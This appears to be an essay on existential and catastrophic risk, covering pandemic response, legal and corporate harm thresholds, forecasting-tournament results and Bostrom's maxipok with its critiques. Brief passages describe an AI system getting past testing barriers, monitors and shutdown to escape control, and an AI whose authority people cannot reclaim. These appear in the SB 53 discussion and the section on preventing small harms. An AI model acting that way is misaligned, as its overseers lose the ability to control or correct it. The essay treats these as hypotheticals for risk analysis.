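Kurzweil and Joy proposed a system that, as Kurzweil described it in 2007, would detect a new virus, sequence it, design a drug or vaccine and "gear up production in a matter of days." He said the methods already existed and only a working system was missing. Nobody built one, but the response to COVID-19 thirteen years later showed which of those steps scientists could do quickly.

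| Step | Date | Days after the genome's publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientists in Shanghai sequence the virus | 5 January 2020 | −6 |
| They publish the genome | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna settles the design of its vaccine | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
| Britain authorises the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech | 2 December 2020 | 326 |
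| Half of the world's people have had at least one dose of a vaccine | About the start of November 2021 | About 660 |

The laboratory work went as fast as Kurzweil had said it would. The scientists in Shanghai needed about two days to sequence the virus once they had a sample, and Moderna's designers needed two more. They were this quick partly because other scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses. (Kurzweil's preferred tool, a drug that switches off a virus's genes by RNA interference, played no significant part, but he had also mentioned vaccines.)

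Designing the vaccine took days, but everything after that took far longer. Pfizer and BioNTech tested their vaccine on more than 40,000 people and had to wait until enough of them caught the disease to show whether it worked. Companies also had to build or convert factories. Even so, 326 days was far faster than the previous record for a new vaccine, which was about four years. By the time Britain authorised the vaccine, about 1.5 million people had died of COVID-19, by official counts. When half the world's people had received a dose, fewer than one in twenty in the poorest countries had.

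Kurzweil warned in 2005 that normal drug regulation would be too slow for a biological attack. If a disease were killing half of the people it infected, governments would surely accept more risk and release a vaccine much sooner. But trials exist because drugs that look right in theory often fail, as did a heart drug Kurzweil praised in 2005. Skipping the trials would have worked well with the vaccine Moderna designed in January 2020, but nobody could have known that at the time.

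How much a delay matters depends on how fast the disease spreads. A fast vaccine can stop a pandemic only if simpler measures have slowed it first. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every four days would reach about 340 cases in a week and 3.3 million in 60 days, and would pass three billion in 100 days if nothing slowed it. If quarantine and masks stretched the doubling time to 20 days, there would be 3,200 cases after 100 days and about eight million after 326 days.

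In 2021 the G7 governments backed a goal of having vaccines ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a new threat. By 2026 nobody had shown this was possible for an unfamiliar virus. The best recent results come from diseases for which scientists had already prepared a vaccine. In 2025 Uganda began a vaccine trial against the Sudan species of Ebola virus four days after declaring an outbreak, because doses were already in the country. Political support has wavered. Also in 2025, the American government cancelled about $500 million of projects to develop mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna and Pfizer used against Covid-19.

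That decision also counts against Kurzweil's claim that people respond more strongly to deadlier threats. They did so in 2020, when governments spent enormous sums and scientists around the world dropped their other work. But before an attack, people respond to the dangers they remember. Much of the money for coronavirus vaccines dried up after the SARS outbreak of 2003 faded.

The response to a disease can begin only when somebody notices it, which is why Kurzweil considered a stealthy virus the most daunting kind. HIV spread among people for decades before American doctors recognised the first cases of AIDS in 1981. Since the 1990s, drugs have kept many infected people alive, but after more than forty years there is still no vaccine. If a virus spread as quietly as HIV and as easily as influenza, a system that responds in days might start only after almost everyone was infected.

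### Does the computer virus analogy still hold?

Kurzweil was right that computer viruses would not destroy the internet. Far more people depend on it now than in 2000, and hardly anyone wants to give it up because of viruses. In 2000 he put the damage from viruses at much less than 0.1% of the internet's benefit, which makes the benefit well over 1,000 times the damage. By 2005 he was saying it was hundreds of times the damage. He offered no calculation for either figure, but it is hard to dispute that the benefit far exceeds the damage.

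His account of how the defence works is less accurate. In 2005 he said that the defence responded to new threats within hours or days and that nobody had taken the internet down "for even a few seconds". Two years earlier, a program called Slammer had infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes, and much of South Korea had lost its connection for hours. Microsoft had published a fix six months before the attack, but many people had not installed it. The same thing happened in 2017, when WannaCry spread around the world two months after Microsoft released a fix, and English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. As with vaccines, designing a defence takes much less time than getting it to everyone who needs it.

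Kurzweil thought the system worked well partly because nobody regulated it, so programmers could send out a defence without having it certified. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. Joy had feared this kind of harm from shields, though in this case people could repair it within days. Kurzweil had rightly answered Joy that autoimmune diseases are no reason to do without an immune system, but the harm from a comparable mistake in a drug given to billions of people might be irreversible.

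Software is also unusually easy to defend. Its owners can disconnect an infected machine, erase it and restore it from a copy, and reproducing a repair costs almost nothing. People and ecosystems have no backup copies. Joy made a similar point in 2000, writing that out-of-control replication on a network can at worst disable machines or bring the network down, while a physical replicator could do much greater damage. Kurzweil replied that people would try harder against a lethal threat, but more effort can't bring back someone who has died.

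AI has weakened the analogy even within computing. An ordinary computer virus follows fixed instructions, so defenders who have analysed it once can recognise it everywhere, but an AI agent can look for another way in when the first one fails. In official tests in 2026, AI systems rapidly got better at attacking computer networks without human help, and the break-in at Hugging Face that July showed that they could do this outside a test.

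Defenders can use the same systems. A company can search its own programs for weaknesses before it sells them, which an outside attacker can't do, and an AI developer can give defenders a new model before releasing it to everyone else. That would be an example of differential technological development. Software might eventually become safer than it was before AI. The danger is greater in the meantime, because an attacker can exploit a weakness as soon as a system finds it, while a hospital or power company may need weeks to test and install the fix. This is a smaller version of the period of vulnerability that Bostrom described.

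Cyberattacks have been recoverable so far, and most future ones probably will be too. A cyberattack could contribute to an existential catastrophe if it helped start a nuclear war or helped an AI permanently escape human control. We can learn little about either risk from the record of computer viruses.

### Which of Kurzweil's premises survive

The case against broad bans has held up best. Since 2000, AI and biotechnology have spread through thousands of companies and laboratories, and a government would have to watch an enormous number of people to stop all of that work. This objection doesn't apply to narrow bans, as Kurzweil accepted. They are most likely to last where a technology offers few benefits that people can't get another way.

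Defences usually improve, but nuclear weapons show that they may not catch up even in eighty years. Joy quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought local defences might one day let through only a few per cent of incoming missiles. If a country fired 1,500 warheads and a shield stopped 97% of them, 45 would still get through. People have avoided nuclear war through deterrence, diplomacy and luck, and hardly at all through the kind of defence Kurzweil had in mind.

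The computer virus analogy suggests only that a self-replicating threat need not overwhelm a society that keeps responding to it. It does not show that people would contain a threat that would be disastrous if it got through even once. Containing a pandemic of that kind would require defences that already work before anybody knows which virus is coming, such as clean indoor air, good masks and vaccines for whole families of viruses. Governments could buy much of this now, and it would also help against ordinary diseases.

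None of these defences would help much against a hostile superintelligence, and Kurzweil himself had no technical defence against one. People might use one AI to guard against another, but they would have to be able to trust the AI protecting them.

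## Where do surveys, laws and AI companies draw the line?

To forecast the loss of "most of humanity's potential" or pass a law against it, people first have to replace it with something they can count. Forecasters, legislators and companies usually count deaths, money or survivors. Their thresholds range from just over 50 people dead or seriously injured to fewer than 5,000 people alive worldwide.

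### Deaths, dollars and survivors

In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) proposed a rough threshold for a global catastrophe. An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion would qualify, even if some region escapes entirely, but an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion would not. They deliberately left the range between these vague. By this standard, global catastrophes are fairly common. Their examples include the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, and humanity as a whole recovered from all of them. Existential risks are a small and especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks.

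The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting study, set its thresholds much higher. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, or over 800 million people today. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says that probably nothing in recorded history would qualify. By its figures, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. This is a practical threshold, since by Rodriguez's estimate of the minimum, 4,000 survivors living close together might still be enough to rebuild the population.

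American federal law defines these risks without numbers. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". According to ProPublica's summary, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the Senate's version also mentioned events that would destroy civilisation. The final act separately defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", so a permanent world dictatorship would not be an existential risk in American law. Congress could be vague because the act mainly orders officials to study the problem. The U.S. Code (2022) requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to coordinate an assessment.

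California needed a more exact definition because its law imposes duties on companies. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced AI models will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but legislators halved the number before passing the bill.

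New York's RAISE Act of 2025 also set its thresholds at 100 people and $1 billion, but legislators adopted California's figures when they amended it in 2026.

The companies' lines are higher. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which models need special safeguards, covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic gave similar figures in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The version it adopted in February 2026 relies more on descriptions of what a model can do. Its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models that could significantly help a team make weapons potentially far more damaging than COVID-19. COVID-19 killed about seven million people by official counts, and probably at least twice as many in reality, so that threshold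 lies above Bostrom and Ćirković's line.

| Who draws the line | Term | Where the line falls | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Global catastrophe | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion is enough; 10,000 deaths or $10 billion is not | 2008 |
| Persuasion tournament | Catastrophe | More than 10% of humans die within five years | 2022 |
| Persuasion tournament | Extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | 2022 |
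| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Global catastrophic risk | Events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" | Enacted 23 December 2022 |
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Existential risk | "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" | Enacted 23 December 2022 |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | In force since 1 January 2026 |
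| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | The same figures as California | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | "death or grave injury of thousands of people" or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" | Version of April 2025 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Higher chemical and biological threshold | Help with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Version of February 2026 |

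An airliner crash can kill more people than California's line requires, and the tournament's line for catastrophe is about 16 million times as high. More importantly, the philosophical definitions require permanent harm, but only the two extinction lines among these tests do, and they leave out every permanent loss that people survive. The monetary lines are furthest from the philosophers' idea because property is the easiest loss to replace. If an AI system burned down $1 billion worth of empty warehouses, the damage would cross California's line, even though the owners could rebuild within a few years.

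### The forecasting tournament

The tournament's organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views about the end of the world could persuade one another. According to Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term predictions. Participants first made forecasts alone, then argued in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. They also answered questions about smaller disasters, such as an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity.

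Paying people for accurate forecasts is difficult when the outcome won't be known until 2100, and impossible if the outcome is human extinction. For the distant questions, the organisers therefore rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, a method they call reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for well-argued explanations.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views during months of discussion, although both had money at stake.

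The historical record is a rough check on the catastrophe figures. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* estimates that disasters killing a tenth of humanity have happened about once every five centuries. At that rate, the chance of at least one between 2022 and 2100 is 1 − 0.998⁷⁸, or about 14%, which lies between the two groups' answers. The tournament counted only disasters that kill that many people within five years, so the comparable figure should be lower if some of the historical disasters took longer.

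The same work finds that a disaster ten times as deadly is about ten times as rare. Extending that pattern to the death of everyone would give one extinction every 5,000 years. That is hard to believe of a species some 300,000 years old, even allowing for the fact that we could only be here to study our history if we had survived. The extinction forecasts therefore have to rest on arguments about particular technologies.

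### What the gap implies about survival

Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives a rough idea of how often people expect a catastrophe to cause extinction. The result is 1 in 9 for superforecasters and 3 in 10 for experts, so both groups think that most disasters that kill a tenth of humanity would leave survivors. The ratios for separate dangers differ much more.

| Danger, and who made the forecast | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinctions per catastrophe |
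| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |
| Natural dangers such as asteroids, superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 1 in 12 |
| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Natural pathogens, superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 1 in 560 |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Even people who doubted that AI would do much harm apparently expected an AI catastrophe to be unusually hard to survive. Their low ratio for engineered pathogens is more surprising, since a designer could aim to kill everyone. (The pathogen figures come from a survey after the tournament, because the organisers' funders worried that open discussion might spread dangerous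 ideas.)

These ratios are approximate. The median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other, and a slow extinction might never kill 10% of people within any five-year period. Forecasters also have the least practice judging very small probabilities.

The tournament's questions didn't cover how often a catastrophe would leave civilisation in permanent ruins, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the gap between catastrophe and extinction the forecasters considered recoverable. If one in ten of the catastrophes that stop short of extinction had this result, total existential risk would rise from 1% to 1.8% on the superforecasters' estimates and from 6% to 7.4% on the experts'.

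### Which group to believe

The people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. Nobody knows whether people who are good at predicting others' opinions are also good at predicting the distant future. If they are, this is a good reason to trust the lower estimates. However, the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasting with one another.

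The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken extinction seriously. In a comment on the institute's announcement, one reader points out that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

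By 2025 the organisers could check forecasts on 38 short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that accuracy had almost no relation to how high a forecaster rated long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

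That error matters because the superforecasters' low estimate for AI depended partly on when they expected powerful systems to arrive. In the survey after the tournament, the organisers asked them to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could replace human labour completely. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with the 0.225% they had given for extinction from AI without it. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The comparison is loose because the questions differed slightly. Still, someone who accepts the superforecasters' reasoning but expects faster AI progress than they did in 2022 should give a higher estimate.

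### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is broader than the tournament's line and closer to the philosophical definition, because it includes a permanent loss that people survive. But the question combines two very different fears. A researcher who expects people to live comfortably under machines they can never overrule might give the same number as one who expects everybody to die. Researchers may also disagree about how much influence people would have to lose to count as disempowered.

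In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked about the outcome in three ways and gave each version to different people.

| Version of the question | Median answer |
| --- | --- |
| AI advances cause the outcome, with no time limit | 5% |
| AI advances cause the outcome within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the outcome, with no time limit | 10% |

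The last result is illogical if all the respondents had the same beliefs. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. People might also destroy themselves with AI weapons that worked as intended. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, yet its median was twice as high. Naming a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine. A similar mistake may explain why adding a time limit made no difference to the median, though some respondents may have thought the danger would come within a century or not at all.

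The AI experts in the tournament (3%) and the researchers (5%) were different people answering different questions over different periods, so the 2-point gap between their figures is not an estimate of the chance of permanent disempowerment. The medians also don't show how widely respondents disagreed. In the 100-year version, the average answer was 14.4%, nearly three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers.

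The format in which people answer can affect their estimates even more than the question does. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, some people answered in percentages and others in odds, such as "1 in 1,000". The typical estimate of extinction was about a million times lower among those who used odds, a difference that would turn 1% into 1 in 100 million. People who see a percentage scale tend to think of numbers between 1 and 99, while odds remind them of lotteries. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be weaker among the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already thought about the subject. This is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could be larger than the whole disagreement between the two groups. The surveys are therefore better evidence of which dangers informed people take most seriously than of how likely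 any of them is.

### Why laws draw the line so low

A law that applied only to existential catastrophes would be useless after one happened, because no court would exist or be free to enforce it. To apply the law beforehand, officials would have to show that a product might destroy humanity's future, and the best-informed people's estimates of that risk differ by more than a factor of ten.

Investigators can verify thresholds such as fifty casualties and $1 billion in damage. California's requirement that the harm come from a "single incident" also makes it easier to show who caused it. Technicians can often trace an AI agent's attack on a hospital network to a model and its developer, but if wages, elections and public debate all deteriorate over thirty years, nobody can say how much one company contributed.

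The most important reason is that regulators want to act while the damage is still small, so the law has to cover what happens before the harm as well as the harm itself. According to a July 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill's reporting system should ensure that authorities track severe or high-risk events and deal with them promptly. The final law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature* explains that the transparency rules are needed because governments cannot respond to dangers from advanced AI unless companies disclose what their systems can do.

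California's law relies on both its own definition and thresholds that AI companies set themselves. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train the largest models must publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They therefore have to look for dangerous abilities before anyone is harmed. But companies racing each other have an obvious reason to choose lenient thresholds.

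SB 53's test can work in court, but it misses slow disasters. Neither the gradual weakening that Kasirzadeh describes nor the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear would necessarily involve a single incident with 50 casualties. A company could fully comply with the law while its products made human officials, soldiers and voters less and less necessary.

### Does preventing small harms prevent large ones?

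Preventing survivable harms should also reduce existential risk where both have the same cause. Suppose an AI system could permanently escape human control only by getting past three safeguards: the barriers around it during testing, the people or programs monitoring it, and the ability to switch it off. If it had a 10% chance of getting past each one, having got past those before it, its chance of getting past all three would be 1 in 1,000. Better engineering that halved each chance would reduce the total to 1 in 8,000. This would reduce existential risk even if a company did the work only to avoid a costly cyberattack or a fine. Engineers would also learn from reports of small escapes which safeguards to strengthen. The benefit would be smaller if a much more capable system could defeat all three safeguards in the same way.

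In other cases a measure could reduce the smaller harm but increase the larger one. Bostrom and Ćirković warn that a precaution against one danger may create new hazards and raise the total risk. Suppose a government puts an AI system in charge of defending its power grid. The yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack falls from 10% to 2%, but people may be unable to take back the system's authority, and the yearly chance of a permanent loss of control rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The kind of harm SB 53 measures is now one-fifth as likely, but the country's contribution to existential risk has doubled. Officials who counted only incidents would see an improvement every year, even as fewer engineers remembered how to run the grid without the system.

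## Should existential risks take priority over recoverable ones?

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes, from best to worst: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, he wrote that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war. He expected most people to think the opposite.

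In a world of eight billion people, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and leaves 80 million survivors, whose descendants could continue human history. The larger war ends that history by killing the survivors too. This comparison looks absurd if we count only deaths, because the larger war adds relatively few. But Parfit pointed out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, whereas civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If all of that possible history lasted a day, everything so far would have taken less than a second.

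The argument assumes that the survivors would probably recover. If they had a 10% chance of failing to recover, the expected loss from the smaller war would include a tenth of all future lives. Parfit would still be right if the future held more than about ten billion lives. If the survivors had only a 50% chance of recovering, most people's answer would be correct.

### Maxipok and its arithmetic

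Bostrom turned this line of thought into a rule he calls *maxipok*: "Maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome,'" meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, and accepts that there are other moral aims. It differs from the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Under that rule, people should simply enjoy the present, because the worst case is extinction whatever they do.

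His best-known calculation has three steps.

1. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, they live 10¹⁸ years between them, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each.
2. One-millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸.
3. Reducing existential risk by that amount therefore saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, which is 100 million.

Bostrom considers this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. When he includes computer minds, he gets at least 10⁵² lives. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, he says, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives. His own figures actually give 10³⁰, and the numbers are so large that common sense doesn't help us notice an error of a factor of ten billion. He also concludes that if someone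 saved a billion lives, the effect on existential risk, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the billion lives.

The argument for maxipok needs six assumptions:

- Lives usually have positive value, and the values add up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
- A life counts equally whenever it takes place, and whether or not the person would have existed anyway.
- A tiny chance of an enormous gain is worth its probability multiplied by its size.
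- If humanity avoids this catastrophe, the 10¹⁶ people really will live. No later disaster or fall in births prevents it.
- Futures without an existential catastrophe are about equally good, so only the chance of reaching one matters.
- People can tell that an action lowers the risk and doesn't raise it.

Anyone who rejects one of these can deny that existential risks have overwhelming priority and still find the concept useful. The criticisms about whose values the definitions reflect, and about how they classify genocide, go further because they apply to the concept itself.

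The assumption about tiny chances is easy to doubt. A donor who pays to reduce the risk by 10⁻⁸ has only a 1 in 100 million chance of achieving anything. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) lists several philosophers who think it reasonable to avoid such gambles. Their objection is much weaker against a project that could cut the risk by a whole percentage point.

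### People who will never exist

On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. People who are never born don't suffer from it, so a strict version of this view gives their absence no weight. The difference between Parfit's two wars is then 80 million deaths, and most people are right that this is smaller than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99% of people.

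Extinction would still be terrible on this view, because it would kill everyone alive. But Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk would save 8 billion × 10⁻⁸ = 80 lives in expectation, instead of 100 million. Thorstad cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets can save a life from malaria. At that price, the reduction is worth $400,000 if only living people count, and $500 billion on Bostrom's figures. A reduction of one percentage point would save 80 million living people in expectation, which is worth $400 billion even if later generations don't count.

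The strict view has trouble with permanent harms that people survive. A world dictatorship would change who met and had children together, so after a few generations everyone living under it would be someone who would not otherwise have been born. If their lives were even barely worth living, the takeover would not count as harming them under the strict view. Parfit made this problem famous, and it affects any policy with very long-term effects, such as where to bury nuclear waste. Most people think it would be wrong to leave descendants a ruined world, whoever those descendants turn out to be.

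That intuition shows that future people matter if they exist, but not that their never existing is as bad as a death. Someone could compromise by giving a possible future life a millionth of the weight of a present one. With 10¹⁶ possible future lives, Bostrom's reduction in risk would still be worth another 100 present lives, more than the 80 it saves among the living. Future lives can therefore outweigh present ones even when they are heavily discounted, though not if they are given no weight at all.

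### If the danger never passes

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, grants that future lives count in full. He asks what happens to people who survive this century and then face the same danger in the next. Suppose each century of human life is worth *v* and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

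If the risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries.

Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* of its present level. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Survivors get this century and the expected future after it, which together are worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

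Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. In a more dangerous world, halving the risk is more likely to save humanity, but humanity can then expect a shorter future, and the two effects cancel out. Removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century.

With Bostrom's population of a billion, a century contains a billion lives. If the risk stays at 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five billion lives, so his 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk saves an expected 50 lives. Reaching 10¹⁶ lives would also require removing nearly all later dangers. Even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years requires a risk below about two in a million per century, some 100,000 times lower than 20%.

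Thorstad tests several assumptions that could support very large estimates of the value of reducing existential risk. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its number, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is still worth only half as much as the first century. If value grows with the square of the number, the same cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the first century. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths as much as one century.

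The argument for prioritizing existential risks does work if humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the time of perils, a dangerous period that ends if humanity survives it. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
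| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far or so soon. Some writers expect humanity to grow wiser, but they don't explain how wisdom would cut the risk a thousandfold. Others hope that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come more from new technology than from consumption, and that countries underpay for public goods such as safety. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six from all causes.

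He deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period. This is a large omission, because many people who worry about AI also think a well-designed superintelligence could prevent wars and stop engineered diseases. If they are right, the dangerous period might last only decades. But a system able to suppress every other danger would need great and lasting power, which a bad regime could use to make itself permanent.

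Supporters of maxipok also don't have to be sure that the danger will pass. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to one in a million per century. That possibility alone makes the cut in the table worth about 160 centuries. This is a good reply for anyone who accepts expected value, though it again depends on a small chance of an enormous gain.

Low birth rates might also limit how many people ever live. In his later paper, Thorstad cites a projection that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Nobody can forecast birth rates centuries ahead, and farmers living after a collapse might have many children again. Still, the projection makes recoverable disasters more important, because a war that killed most of today's parents would also prevent many of those future births.

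The value of Bostrom's reduction therefore depends almost entirely on the assumptions.

| What counts | Lives saved by a cut of one-millionth of a percentage point | Worth at $5,000 a life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁶ future lives | 100 million | $500 billion |
| 30 billion people still to be born | 300 | $1.5 million |
| Only people alive now | 80 | $400,000 |
| A billion people per century, with a constant 20% risk | 50 | $250,000 |

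Even in the last row, cutting the risk by a full percentage point would be worth $250 billion. Existential risks therefore deserve a great deal of money wherever people can reduce them substantially. Under the sceptical assumptions, however, it no longer follows that an immeasurably small reduction outweighs almost anything else.

Assumptions about future risk can change which programmes look like the best value. Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1% of its present level. On the most favourable of their three models, it would cost between 13 cents and $5 for each year of life saved. Thorstad recalculates this figure assuming that overall existential risk is 20% a century and that the programme reduces risk only in the present century, and gets $250 to $1,000. The best global health charities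 save a year of life for about $100.

### Permanent losses that are not drastic

*Beyond Existential Risk* accepts that the far future matters enormously but rejects maxipok. In its main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but make society more authoritarian and less diverse, permanently reducing the value of the future by 5%. If the future is otherwise worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Under maxipok, the government is still the right choice, because only the 1% chance of extinction counts and the 5% loss is ignored.

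The 5% loss is permanent but far too small to be existential. People who sorted every danger into existential or recoverable would overlook it, even though it does five times as much harm as the extinction risk in the example.

Maxipok would still be a good guide if such cases were very rare, as they would be if nearly all likely futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Bostrom has suggested that many civilisations, once good enough, would gradually approach the best path. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid finding out.

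Another defence is that goodness has an upper limit. A free and happy world of a hundred billion people already seems close to perfect, so perhaps any decent future would come near the maximum. But there doesn't seem to be a limit to how bad things can get, since a hell ten times larger seems about ten times worse. Futures could therefore differ enormously in how bad they were.

A third defence of maxipok holds that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than ordinary uses, so a future without it is worth almost nothing by comparison. Even if that is true, different groups might divide up space. If groups controlling 30% of it used their share perfectly, the future would be worth about 30% of the maximum. This reply is the most persuasive point against maxipok because it doesn't depend on any particular theory of what is good.

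Maxipok still has one practical advantage, which is that everyone can recognise extinction, while nobody could know whether a world government would make the future 5% worse or only 0.5% worse, in which case it would be worth having. Bostrom also offered maxipok only as a rough guide. *Beyond Existential Risk* would replace it with a wider focus on "grand challenges", which include any event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth. These would still include extinction, along with the rights of digital minds and the ownership of other star systems. This criticism therefore weakens the special status of existential risks, but it gives no reason to put recoverable disasters first.

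### Whose idea of a good future?

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that the usual definitions of existential risk reflect one group's vision of what humanity should become. It calls this vision the techno-utopian approach and identifies three beliefs in it: that people should explore becoming something more than human, that the total amount of well-being is what matters, and that effects on the far future should often decide what to do now. Its most telling example is a contented society with little new technology, whose stagnation Bostrom considers "of comparable seriousness" to extinction.

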